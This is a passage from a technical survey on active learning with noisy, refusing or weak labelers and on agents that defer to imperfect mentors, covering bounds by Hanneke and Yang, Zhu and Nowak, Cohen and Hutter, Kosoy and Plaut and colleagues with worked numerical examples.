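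Hanneke and Yang describe this condition with a number α, which equals 1/(1 + b) in the example. They prove that, for a threshold with α below one half, the number of chosen questions grows as (1/ε)^(2 − 2α), with upper and lower bounds that match up to constant and logarithmic factors. Learning from randomly drawn examples takes about (1/ε)^(2 − α) labels. As b grows, α approaches zero, both exponents approach 2, and choosing the questions saves less and less.

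The errors may also follow no pattern. Suppose the best threshold disagrees with the mechanic on a share ν of machines, which could be anywhere. In *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) report that learning from randomly chosen machines then takes about ν/ε² labels, while a standard active algorithm takes about θν²/ε². The factor θ, called the *disagreement coefficient*, measures how much of the data the remaining candidate rules disagree about as they get closer to the best one. For some kinds of rule, θ is so large that it cancels the saving in labels. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed θ from the main term of the bound and showed that the result is optimal. For every kind of rule, choosing the questions therefore reduces the main term from about ν/ε² to about ν²/ε².

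For a threshold and an excess error of 0.001, the numbers look roughly like this, ignoring constants and minor factors:

| Labeler | Chosen questions | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 10 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy 0.6 everywhere | 250 | 5,000 |
| Gets worse near the boundary, b = 2 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Arbitrary errors, ν = 0.1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

An extreme case shows why no algorithm can avoid this loss. Zhu and Nowak (2022) attribute the case to Kääriäinen in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*. All examples are identical, and the label is "faulty" with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. Choosing which example to ask about doesn't help, so any algorithm needs about 1/ε² labels to tell which probability is correct.

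### Rules that are hard to search for

Even without noise, a rule can take many questions to learn. Suppose machines fail only within a narrow band of vibration, such as 0.62 to 0.67. Until the operator finds a faulty machine, she learns from each "sound" only that the band doesn't include that level. She may need about twenty questions to find the band, after which she can locate each end by halving.

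Hanneke and Yang measure this difficulty with the *star number*. Given one rule, it is the size of the largest set of examples in which each example has an alternative rule that differs from the first on that example and no other in the set. To confirm the first rule, an agent must check every example in the set. The star number is 2 for thresholds, about 40 for bands at least 0.05 wide, and infinite for bands of any width. With a perfect labeler and no minimum width, choosing questions is essentially no better than taking random labels in the worst case. Heavy noise near the boundary removes most of the difference between thresholds and bands, because settling the noisy labels then takes more questions than finding the band.

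*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) finds a similar two-part formula for the number of questions when the rule divides normally distributed data with a flat boundary in d dimensions and the agent can invent its own examples to ask about. If the rarer class makes up a share p of the data, the agent needs about 1/p or 1/ε questions, whichever is smaller, plus d times a power of log(1/ε). To handle arbitrary errors, it settles for an error rate within a constant factor of the best rule's. For decision trees, which classify an example through a series of simple tests, *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives an algorithm whose number of questions grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size, under certain assumptions.

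### Finding the boundary from refusals

A labeler who declines to answer can be more helpful than one who guesses. Yan and colleagues designed an algorithm for thresholds that uses both the labels and the refusals. They measure error as the distance between the learned boundary and the true one, so in what follows ε means that distance. If Δ is the distance from an example x to the true boundary, they consider three increasingly strict conditions on the labeler:

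1. Refusals never become rarer closer to the boundary, and answers are never more likely to be wrong than right. In symbols, P(refusal at x) ≤ P(refusal at x′) whenever x is at least as far from the boundary as x′, and P(wrong, given an answer) ≤ ½.
2. Refusals and errors also stay below limits that tighten away from the boundary. P(refusal) ≤ 1 − f(Δ), where f never decreases as Δ grows, and P(wrong, given an answer) ≤ ½(1 − CΔ^b).
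3. Refusals rise steadily toward the boundary. P(refusal) = 1 − f(Δ), and f falls by at least a fixed share c whenever the distance shrinks by a third or more, so f(t) ≤ (1 − c)f(s) if t ≤ 2s/3.

The algorithm starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Ask about the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the interval. Record whether the labeler answers and what the answer is.
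2. Compare the refusals. If the labeler has answered significantly more often at the quarter point than at the midpoint, the boundary must be closer to the midpoint, so discard the first quarter of the interval. If the same is true of the three-quarter point, discard the last quarter.
3. Compare the labels. If the quarter point has received significantly more "sound" than "faulty" labels, the boundary is to its right, so discard the first quarter. If the three-quarter point has received significantly more "faulty" labels, discard the last quarter.
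4. If no test succeeds, ask about the same three points again. Otherwise, start over with the remaining interval. Stop when its length is at most 2ε, and return its midpoint.

For ε = 0.01, the algorithm has to discard a quarter fourteen times. The agent checks the results after every round, which would normally increase the risk of a false alarm. Yan and colleagues therefore use a significance threshold strict enough to keep the total risk low however many rounds it takes. This works only if the labeler gives a fresh answer each time a question is repeated.

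If the algorithm stops, the first condition alone is enough to make its result correct. The other two determine how long it takes. Suppose the labeler answers with probability f(Δ) = Δ^a. Learning from the labels then takes about ε^(−a − 2b) questions, while learning from steadily rising refusals takes about ε^(−a). With a = b = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is roughly a million questions compared with a hundred, ignoring constants and logarithms. Yan and colleagues prove lower bounds that nearly match both rates (for the refusals, when a is at most 2). The agent doesn't need to know a, b or f, because it continues until either the labels or the refusals provide strong enough evidence.

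The difference is so large because the labels become almost useless near the boundary, while the refusals remain informative. At a distance of 0.01, the labeler answers 1% of the time and is right in 50.5% of those answers. Telling an accuracy of 50.5% from one of 49.5%, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 27,000 answers and therefore about 2.7 million questions. But she answers twice as often at a distance of 0.02, and telling an answer rate of 1% from one of 2% takes only about 1,500 questions at the same risk. The agent can therefore find the boundary even if every label she gives is a coin toss, provided it knows which class lies on which side.

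If the refusal rate doesn't rise toward the boundary, refusals only slow the agent down. In the earlier example, the labeler declines 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Once the interval lies inside this range, all three points draw refusals at the same rate, so only the label tests can succeed. The agent then asks about three questions for each answer it gets and learns nothing from the refusals.

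Refusals can also mislead the agent if the first condition fails. Suppose the boundary is at 0.1, but the labeler declines most often around 0.5 because she has rarely seen machines in that range. She answers more often at 0.25 than at 0.5, so the agent permanently discards everything below 0.25, including the boundary.

Yan and colleagues also compare a labeler who guesses when she doesn't know with one who declines to answer. Suppose each knows the answer with probability Δ. Learning from the one who guesses takes about 1/ε² questions, while learning from the one who declines takes about 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 questions versus 100. An agent that can choose its instructions should therefore tell the labeler to decline when in doubt, as long as she becomes less certain closer to the boundary.

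The method extends to rules with several inputs if the boundary is smooth. The agent searches for the boundary along a grid of parallel lines and joins up the results. With two inputs, a fairly smooth boundary and ε = 0.01, about ten lines are enough, but each further input multiplies the number by ten.

### Cases with no right answer to learn

Many active learners ask about the cases they are most uncertain about, which can waste most of their questions when some labels are inherently random. Suppose 99% of the machines the operator is unsure about have an intermittent fault that shows up in half of all inspections. The other 1% are a new model that would get the same verdict every time. An agent that asks about each uncertain machine as it arrives will use, on average, 99 of every 100 questions on intermittent faults, without ever resolving its uncertainty about those verdicts. If it can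 ask only 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that it never asks about the new model.

Zhu and Nowak prove a general version of this. For any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which every learner of this type has an expected excess error of at least a constant times 1/B, while their own algorithm reaches a much smaller error. They solve the problem by letting the learner itself abstain. For each example, their algorithm works out the range of probabilities of "faulty" according to all the models that still fit the data reasonably well. With an abstention margin of γ = 0.05, it can then do one of three things:

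- If the range is 0.6 to 0.9, every remaining model favors "faulty", so the agent predicts "faulty" without asking.
- If the range is 0.47 to 0.54, the label is close to a coin toss whichever model is right, so the agent abstains without asking.
- If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, the agent asks.

An abstention counts as ½ − γ of an error, here 0.45, slightly less than a guess. The number of labels needed is then proportional to 1/γ² times a power of log(1/ε) and factors for the complexity of the models. This result doesn't assume low noise. When the set of models is finite and another measure of its complexity is bounded, a second version of the algorithm needs a number of labels that doesn't depend on ε. A smaller γ makes abstention less attractive and increases the number of labels needed, since 1/γ² is 400 at γ = 0.05 but 10,000 at γ = 0.01.

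This result depends on how the agent is scored. Zhu and Nowak compare the agent with the best rule that never abstains, so the slightly lower penalty for abstaining can make up for the cases it hasn't resolved. If they compared it with the best rule that may abstain, the advantage would disappear, because the agent would have to determine whether a probability lay just inside or outside the margin, which again takes about 1/ε² labels. The guarantee also assumes that one of the models gives the true probabilities, or comes close.

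If the agent has to give an answer every time, it can toss a coin instead of abstaining. This raises the error rate by at most γ times the share of examples that are near coin tosses. If that share is 20% and γ is 0.05, the increase is at most 0.01. In medicine or other risky work, it may make more sense to send these cases to a person. The algorithm is designed to abstain only when the true probability is within γ of one half, so the person wouldn't receive easy cases. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis posted online in 2025, Zhu (2023) extends the method to neural networks and obtains similar savings.

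### Cheap labels and expensive ones

An agent can often get labels from both a cheap, unreliable source and an expensive, reliable one. Zhang and Chaudhuri give the example of medical images that either a resident or an experienced physician could label. They call the resident the *weak labeler* and the physician the *strong labeler*, and aim to predict the physician's labels while asking her for as few as possible.

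Their algorithm trains a second classifier, the *difference classifier*, to predict where the two will disagree. If it predicts disagreement on a case, the agent asks the physician for the label; otherwise the agent asks the resident. When the difference classifier misses a disagreement, the resident's mistake goes into the training data as though it were correct. If the classifier regularly misses the same disagreements, more data won't help. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore limit how often it may miss a disagreement, and only then minimize the number of questions to the physician.

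Training the difference classifier also requires labels from the physician. To use fewer of them, the agent trains it only on examples where the remaining candidate rules disagree. If those make up 5% of the data, the classifier needs about a twentieth as many labels as it would to cover everything. When the best rule is imperfect, then as ε shrinks, the number of labels the classifier needs becomes small compared with the number needed to learn the main rule.

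The saving depends on how good the resident is at hard cases. If he agrees with the physician except close to the boundary, the agent saves many questions to the physician early on. Later it asks almost only about cases near the boundary, and the difference classifier sends nearly all of them to the physician. Zhang and Chaudhuri also note that their method works poorly when the weak labeler's errors are random, because the difference classifier then has no pattern to learn.

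In *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022) avoid having to predict the disagreements. Their agent collects a weak label for every uncertain example and strong labels for a random sample of them. It then estimates a candidate rule's error from the weak labels and uses the sample to correct the estimate. Suppose the rule disagrees with the weak labels on 12% of all the examples. On the sample, it disagrees with the weak labels 13% of the time and with the strong labels 15% of the time. The agent adds the 2-percentage-point difference to the 12% and estimates the rule's error at 14%.

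This estimate is right on average however bad the weak labels are. If they are mostly right, the correction varies little from sample to sample, so a small sample is enough. The number of strong labels needed is then roughly proportional to the weak labeler's error rate, apart from the labels needed to measure that rate. The agent stops using the weak labels if their error rate on the uncertain examples is too high compared with that of the best rule, so in theory it never needs many more strong labels than it would without weak ones.

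Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on MNIST-C, a collection of corrupted images of handwritten digits. The true labels served as the strong labeler, and classifiers trained on other kinds of corruption served as weak labelers. The agent needed about 40% as many strong labels as passive learning and 56% as many as ordinary active learning. With weak labels that were wrong at random, it saved up to 80%. When half the weak labels were random, it lost the benefit of choosing its questions, perhaps because it took too long to decide whether the weak labeler was worth using.

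### Language models as weak labelers

Language models are well suited to be the weak labeler, with a person as the strong one. Chen and colleagues mention content review, where a pre-trained model can label a post at almost no cost but may get it wrong. Suppose a language model labels contracts for an agent that would otherwise need 10,000 labels from a lawyer. The best model in the test on Colombian law had an overall error rate of 9.5%. If the error rate is the same on the cases the agent is unsure about, the method of Chen and colleagues would cut the lawyer's labels to roughly 950, plus those needed to check the model. If a lawyer's label costs 1 and a model's costs 0.001, 100,000 labels from the model add 100 to the bill.

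The relevant error rate is the model's rate on the uncertain cases, which may be much higher than its average. If that rate is 30%, the agent would still need about 3,000 labels from the lawyer. Asking several models may not help much, because they make many of the same errors.

Training on the model's labels alone is cheaper still, but the agent then copies the model's systematic mistakes. Suppose the model always misreads a clause that appears in 5% of contracts. A rule that matches the model's labels perfectly will get that 5% wrong, however many contracts it is trained on. A random sample of the lawyer's labels would reveal the problem if it included a contract with that clause, and a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one.

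### Choosing between active questions and random labels

Active learning has costs that the bounds leave out. The agent has to wait for each answer, or at least each batch, before it can choose the next question. The labels it collects also come mostly from hard cases, so they are a poor guide to the rule's overall accuracy and may be less useful for training a different kind of rule later. An agent can decide whether to accept these costs as follows:

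1. **Start with random labels.** Set some aside as a test set and use the rest to train a first rule. If one class is rare, continue until there are several examples of it. A class that makes up 2% of the data takes about fifty labels to appear once.
2. **Estimate the error of the best rule.** Increase the amount of training data and see where the error on the test set levels off. If it levels off at ν, choosing questions may cut the number of labels to a fraction of about ν, ignoring constants. If a chosen question costs k times as much as a random label, active learning looks promising when kν is well below 1. At ν = 0.05 and k = 3 it is 0.15, but at ν = 0.4 it is 1.2, and random labels are the better choice.
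3. **Look for labels that are close to coin tosses.** Ask the labeler, or several labelers, about some of the uncertain examples again. If the answers on certain kinds of example split evenly, let the learner abstain on these instead of asking about them.
4. **Check where the labeler declines.** If refusals become more common toward the boundary of the first rule, use them to choose the next questions. If they are equally common everywhere, count them only as an extra cost. If they cluster somewhere else, don't use them to locate the boundary.
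5. **Compare the two methods on a small budget.** Train one rule on chosen questions and another on the same number of random labels, then compare them on the test set. This can detect a large difference cheaply, but telling a rule with 90% accuracy from one with 92% takes about 2,200 test labels. If the whole project needs fewer labels than that, it is cheaper to skip the comparison and rely on the estimate of kν.

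## Acting under a mentor who is not optimal

A mentor's error, like a labeler's, gives the agent a bad example to learn from, but it also changes the agent's situation, because the agent has to continue from wherever the mentor's action leads. If the agent will eventually act alone, it matters whether the mentor's actions are safe enough to copy and whether the agent can learn to do better than the mentor.

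A mentor can be safe without being skilled. Cohen and Hutter describe one who flips a fair coin at every step to choose between heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so he averages 0.75. He never does anything dangerous, but an agent could get 1 at every step by always choosing heads. The reward that can be guaranteed in theory for an agent with this mentor ranges from nothing to almost 1, depending on what the agent observes and how it decides when to ask.

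### When the pessimistic agent defers

The hypotheses that Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent takes into account, which together cover more than a share β of its belief, are its *credible set*. The value V of a policy is the discounted average of its future rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case across this set. The value of that worst case is

Y = max over policies π of (min over credible hypotheses ν of V(π, ν)).

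At each step, the agent also decides whether to *defer*, which means letting the mentor choose the action:

1. Draw one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor's policy, each according to its current probability.
2. Calculate X, the value of following that mentor policy in that environment from now on.
3. Draw a positive random number Z, for example one between 0 and 2 with all values equally likely.
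4. Defer if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. Otherwise, follow the policy with the best worst case.

With X = 0.6 and Y = 0.5, the agent defers only if Z is below 0.1, which happens 5% of the time. With X = 0.4, it never defers, because Z is always positive.

The agent asks poor mentors less often because it learns about the mentor from the actions he takes when it defers. Suppose Y is 0.5 and the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to be skilled, with X = 0.6, or clumsy, with X = 0.4. The agent then defers on 2.5% of steps. If the mentor's actions make it 90% sure that he is clumsy, it defers on only 0.5%. A more pessimistic agent asks the same mentor more often, because adding hypotheses to the credible set can only lower Y. At Y = 0.2, the skilled mentor acts 20% of the time.

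When Y = 0, the agent defers no matter how bad the mentor is. Every policy earns nothing ever again under some credible hypothesis, so the agent has no plan it trusts. Suppose the agent is at the fork in the Heaven or Hell problem and can't rule out either arrangement of the two roads. It defers even if it is nearly certain that this mentor picks the wrong road 90% of the time. An operator can do the opposite of what a contrarian mechanic says, but the agent can't reverse this mentor's choice, because the mentor takes the action himself.

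### Precedents and the mentor's mistakes

Cohen and Hutter accept this weakness because deferring at Y = 0 is part of their main safety result. For any event that has never happened, consider a "doomsday" version of the true environment that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Both versions make the same predictions until then, so no observation can lower the doomsday version's probability relative to the true one's. If β is high enough, the doomsday version stays in the credible set, and any policy that would cause the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a policy with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, defers.

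The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the doomsday version. If w is 0.001, keeping this bound to 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999. The designer can lower the required β by first letting the mentor act alone for a while, because the evidence from this period raises the probability of the true environment and of its doomsday version together. The event only has to be simple enough for one of the agent's hypotheses to detect, and nobody has to describe it beforehand or even think of it.

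The theorem doesn't cover the mentor's own actions. If he causes the event and rewards continue, the doomsday version turns out to be false, and the theorem then gives no assurance that the agent will avoid causing the same event. For example, if the mentor once skips a safety inspection without consequences, this protection against skipping inspections is lost, although a more specific event, such as skipping two in a row, is still unprecedented.

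### What the pessimistic agent achieves in the long run

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy are both among the agent's hypotheses, and that true rewards never fall below some positive amount. They prove that, with probability 1, any shortfall of the agent's own policy relative to the mentor's shrinks to zero, as does the probability of deferring. The mentor's policy can be random and depend on the whole history, so the results also cover erratic mentors.

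These results concern an unlimited future and don't bound how long the agent needs. They also compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position, so an agent that has already made a ruinous mistake can still match him. The theorem about precedents has to rule out such mistakes separately.

With the coin-flipping mentor, the agent's value is at least 0.75 in the long run. Cohen and Hutter prove that it also plays heads more than half the time, whatever β is, so an observer could eventually tell it apart from the mentor. But as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, as long as one of its hypotheses can detect such actions.

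Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that the agent would do much better than a human mentor. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern in its observations that is at least 99% certain to be real. They hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit such patterns. Nobody can directly test whether the agent would do better, because calculating its choices is feasible only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

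Cohen and colleagues designed an earlier agent, Mentee, that also matches its mentor in the limit and defers less and less. It hands control to the mentor for bursts of various lengths, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn about the environment. This rule does not depend directly on reward. A mentor who tries strange things may teach Mentee a great deal while earning very little, whereas the pessimistic agent stops asking him once it is sure that he would earn less than Y, unless Y is zero. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee still earned more than the mentor, and more than agents that explore on their own to eventually become optimal.

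### Outdoing a mentor who is only safe

Kosoy proves a stronger result, in which the agent approaches the best possible policy and not just the mentor's. In return, the mentor must be ε-sane, so he never enters a trap and always has a probability above ε of taking a best long-term action. The agent has N hypotheses, each of which describes both a finite MDP and how the mentor acts in it, and he must be ε-sane under all of them. The agent knows the reward in each state but not where its actions lead. Its algorithm works as follows:

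1. Give every hypothesis the same probability.
2. Draw a hypothesis according to the current probabilities, and adopt the best policy under it for a fixed number of steps.
3. At each step, check the action that this policy recommends. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take it in this state, *delegate*, which again means letting him act. Otherwise, take the action.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's choice.
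5. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis from step 2, use the rest of the interval to take actions that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis, or delegate if there are none. Then return to step 2.

A sane mentor never takes a fatal action. So if he might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, and the true hypothesis is still among them, the action is safe. The agent uses the mentor mainly to learn which actions are safe, and learns which ones give high reward largely by acting. For example, the coin-flipping mentor might play either side under every hypothesis, so the agent never delegates to him. It learns for itself that heads gives more reward, and its average reward approaches 1.

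Kosoy limits the number of delegations with an argument about information. When the agent delegates in step 3, hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η imply that the mentor takes the recommended action with probability above ε, and others with a combined probability of at least η imply that he never does. Watching him helps to tell these apart, and removes an average amount of uncertainty that is at least proportional to ηε. The agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most about

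ln N / (ηε),

up to a constant factor. With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300. A higher η would reduce it, but would also make the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis by accident. That risk is at most η(N − 1), which is 9% here. Cutting η to 0.001 reduces it to 0.9% but raises the number of delegations to about 23,000.

The designer has to choose η and the length of the intervals in advance to suit the agent's planning horizon. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step, it effectively plans over H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. With the best choices, the bound on the average loss per step shrinks as H^(−1/4), and the bound on delegations grows as H^(1/4). Making the horizon 16 times as long therefore halves the bound on average loss and doubles the bound on delegations, which cuts the bound on the share of steps delegated to an eighth.

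A mentor who rarely picks the best action raises the bounds surprisingly little. With A actions, the regret bound is proportional to (1/ε + A)^(1/4) and the delegation bound to (1/ε + A)^(3/4). If there are four actions, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.05 raises 1/ε + A from 6 to 24, which multiplies the regret bound by about 1.4 and the delegation bound by about 2.8. The shortest horizon for which Kosoy's result holds also becomes five times as long. The number of hypotheses affects the bounds far more, since having ten times as many multiplies both by more than 30.

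### Why one fatal action breaks the guarantee

Kosoy's mentor may be wrong most of the time, but he must never take a fatal action. Suppose the agent at the fork has two hypotheses about which road leads to Heaven. If the mentor always takes the right road, the first hypothesis the agent draws recommends a road that the mentor would never take under the other hypothesis. The agent therefore delegates, and the mentor's choice shows which hypothesis is true.

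Now suppose that the mentor takes the wrong road 1% of the time and that both hypotheses allow for this. He might then take either road under either hypothesis, so both roads pass the check. The agent follows whichever hypothesis it draws and ends up in Hell half the time, without having asked him anything. If it had let him choose, it would have ended up there 1% of the time.

If the hypotheses instead wrongly imply that the mentor never makes a fatal mistake, the agent delegates to him and is exposed to his errors each time. If each delegation carries a 0.1% risk of entering a trap, an agent that delegates 2,300 times has a 90% chance of entering one.

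*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier essay in the same line of work, allows some risk of fatal actions. Its mentor is a "soft maximizer", who may take any action but takes those with higher long-term value more often. Let b measure how strongly he favors them, and let t be the agent's planning horizon. The agent delegates on about t^(2/3) steps and loses about 1/b of the total value each time, so its overall loss is about t^(2/3)/b. The guarantee therefore holds only if b grows faster than t^(2/3). Delegating less would not reduce the loss, because the agent would then lose more through its own mistakes.

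The discussion below the essay gives an example with three actions: one earns a reward of 1, one earns nothing, and one leads into a trap. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the mentor's chance of taking the fatal action has to be roughly e^(−100) or less, but he can take the useless action almost as often as the good one. He earns about half the available reward, while the agent learns to earn nearly all of it. If his chance of taking the fatal action stayed the same as the horizon grew, the agent's regret would grow in proportion to the horizon.

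In that version, the agent doesn't see the rewards and can learn which action is best only from the mentor, so the mentor has to choose the best action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* lets the agent see the rewards, so the mentor needs only some chance of choosing a nearly optimal action.

### Corruption, catastrophes and long histories

Both essays also allow for "corrupt" states, in which the mentor is no longer a reliable guide, for example because someone has manipulated him, replaced him or tampered with his messages. In *Merely Sane Advisor*, the reward signal can fail in these states too. The mentor has to be sane only in uncorrupted states, but he must be able to avoid every catastrophe by himself. *Merely Sane Advisor* calls this requirement "unrealistic for humans in the real world" and unsuitable for an agent whose purpose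 is to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent.

A further relaxation covers mentors who can recognize a way out of danger but can't find one. Suppose that every step carries a 1 in 24 million chance of catastrophe until someone enters and confirms the right code of 30 binary digits. Confirming a wrong code causes the catastrophe at once. There are about a billion possible codes, so a mentor who tries them at random almost certainly fails. But he sometimes confirms the right code when he sees it, and he almost never confirms a wrong one. An agent with a short list of candidate codes can enter one in 30 steps and then hand control to him. The mentor has to be fully sane only after the danger has passed, and may lose a little long-term value before then. The agent does nearly as well as possible if the best policy ends the danger quickly and the mentor's losses are small enough relative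 to the horizon.

No such guarantee can cover every environment in which the future depends on the whole history. Suppose an agent makes a series of choices between *a* and *b* and then commits itself. In one world it later earns 1 for every *a*, and in the other it earns 1 for every *b*, but it sees no rewards until it has committed. A wrong choice loses only 1, so a mentor who avoids large losses may still flip a coin each time in both worlds. Watching him then doesn't help the agent tell which world it is in, and the rewards arrive too late to help. After 1,000 choices, its possible earnings in the two worlds add up to at most 1,000, so in one of them it gets 500 or less. The best time to commit gets later as the horizon grows, so the agent keeps losing half the value, whereas with a fixed number of choices the loss would become negligible over a long enough horizon.

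### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and Hutter's agent and Kosoy's both update probabilities for a list of complete hypotheses, which is rarely feasible in a complicated environment. Plaut and colleagues' agent instead asks the mentor when its situation is far from any it has asked about before. This assumes that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is usually a good guide to a 3.1 mm spot.

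They call this *local generalization*. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in situation s, and let v(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe there. Then

|v(s, m(s)) − v(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

for some constant L, which the agent doesn't have to know.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. In an earlier paper using the same approach, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations that the policies in the class can sort into two groups in every possible way. It is 1 for a cut-off on a single scale, such as "shut the machine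 down if it vibrates more than this". When the class has a finite VC dimension, their guarantee also requires that the situations not be too concentrated on a few hard cases.

The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Predict what the mentor would do.
2. Look for an earlier question, asked in a situation within distance r of this one, to which the mentor's answer was the predicted action.
3. If there is no such question, ask the mentor, follow his answer and store it.
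4. If there is one, take the predicted action. On a small random share of steps, ask anyway and use the answer to improve the predictions.

In the version that Plaut and colleagues write out in full, a weighted vote among candidate policies produces the predictions. When a training answer contradicts a candidate, that candidate's weight falls by about 63% relative to the candidates that agreed with the answer.

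A low average risk isn't enough here, because an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The earlier paper therefore proves that the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero as the number of steps T grows. The 2025 paper uses this to bound regret, the loss of reward. It splits regret into the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would and the loss from acting worse than he would in those situations. A single bad action can spoil all the remaining steps, so regret can be about T times the total extra risk. Because that risk goes to zero, regret still grows more slowly than T.

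If n numbers describe a situation, both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent that acts for a million steps asks about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10. It needs so many because its questions have to cover the whole range of situations. Plaut and colleagues suggest that collecting a set of examples in advance could reduce the number considerably. Their agent also needs a perfect way to tell whether a situation is familiar, which they acknowledge is still a major open problem.

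### Why the agent cannot notice a bad mentor

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn by acting alone from the same starting point. This comparison is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's, because an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided keeps accumulating regret. But neither comparison penalizes an agent for copying the mentor's mistakes.

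Plaut and colleagues' agent cannot discover those mistakes because it never sees a reward. If every reward r were replaced with 1 − r, the situations and the mentor's answers would stay the same, so the agent would behave exactly as before, even though a mentor who had been the best possible would now be the worst. If the mentor shuts machines down at a vibration of 0.6 when 0.5 would be better, the agent learns to shut them down at 0.6, and more questions only make it more certain that this is his rule. The advantage is that the guarantee holds for every reward function at once, so nobody has to specify the right one.

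A mentor who always makes the same mistake in the same situation still has a fixed policy and so satisfies the assumptions. Random errors violate them because the learning result requires some policy in the class to predict every answer correctly, and no fixed policy can do that if the mentor gives different answers to the same question. With the coin-flipping mentor, every fixed policy is wrong about half the time. When no policy is perfect, the standard bounds on prediction errors grow roughly as √T, which Plaut and colleagues say is too fast for their proof.

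Local generalization also fails, because it implies that two answers to the same question are equally safe, which isn't true if one of them was a slip. If a mentor slips in 1% of his answers, the agent takes a wrong action about once in every hundred times that it asks because a situation is unfamiliar. It also stores the wrong answers. If the prediction program later suggests the same wrong action in a similar situation, the agent finds a stored answer that seems to support it and takes the action without asking.

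An agent that could infer what its mentor intends despite such slips might be much safer than the mentor. Suppose he makes a fatal slip once in 100,000 steps. If he acted alone for a million steps, he would almost certainly enter a trap. If the agent followed only 32,000 of his answers and otherwise did what he normally intends, the probability of entering a trap would be about 27%. But *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* showed that working out what he intends can be impossible without assumptions about how noise affects his actions. Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic agent can handle randomness because their hypotheses about the mentor include such assumptions.

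The table compares the three approaches, where H is the planning horizon, T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. The growth rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Delegation (Kosoy) | Asking when unfamiliar (Plaut and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the mentor | His policy, random or not, is among the agent's hypotheses | He never enters a trap and takes a best action with probability above ε | He has one fixed action per situation, from a known and learnable class |
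| Assumptions about the environment | It is among the agent's hypotheses, and rewards stay above zero | It is one of N finite MDPs | Similar situations call for similar actions |
| Does the agent see rewards? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparison policy | The mentor's, from the agent's current position | The best policy, from the start | The mentor's, from the start |
| Guarantee | Matches the mentor in the limit, and is unlikely to be the first to cause an event if β is high enough | Average loss per step shrinks as H^(−1/4) | Regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
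| Number of questions | Probability of asking goes to zero, with no bound on the total | Grows as H^(1/4) | Grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Average reward with the coin-flipping mentor | At least 0.75 in the long run | Approaches 1 | No guarantee |

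## Language-model agents that decide when to ask a person

An assistant built on a language model often has to ask because the request is ambiguous. If a user types "book me a flight to London", the agent can guess whether she wants the cheapest flight or the fastest, or it can interrupt her to ask. She is the expert because nobody knows better what she wants, but she can still misread the question, forget a detail or dismiss it. Several groups published methods in 2026 for deciding when to interrupt, and tested them almost entirely on simulated users who answer truthfully.

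### Putting a price on a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate what an answer would be worth. Suppose the agent thinks the user wants the cheapest flight with probability 0.6 and the fastest with probability 0.4. The right booking pays 1, the wrong one pays nothing, and a question costs the user 0.05 in effort. The agent then takes these steps:

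1. List the possible intentions and have the model give each a probability, here 0.6 and 0.4.
2. Average the payoff of each action over the intentions. The best action, booking the cheapest flight, has an expected payoff of 0.6.
3. Have the model write a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "Does price matter more to you than speed?", and predict how a user with each intention would reply.
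4. For each possible reply, have the model estimate the probabilities again as though it had received that reply, and find the payoff of the best action. Average these payoffs, weighted by how likely each reply is. The result is 1 if the reply always reveals the intention.
5. Subtract the payoff of acting now and the user's effort: 1 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.35.
6. If the best question leaves a positive remainder, ask it and start again with the real reply. Otherwise, act.

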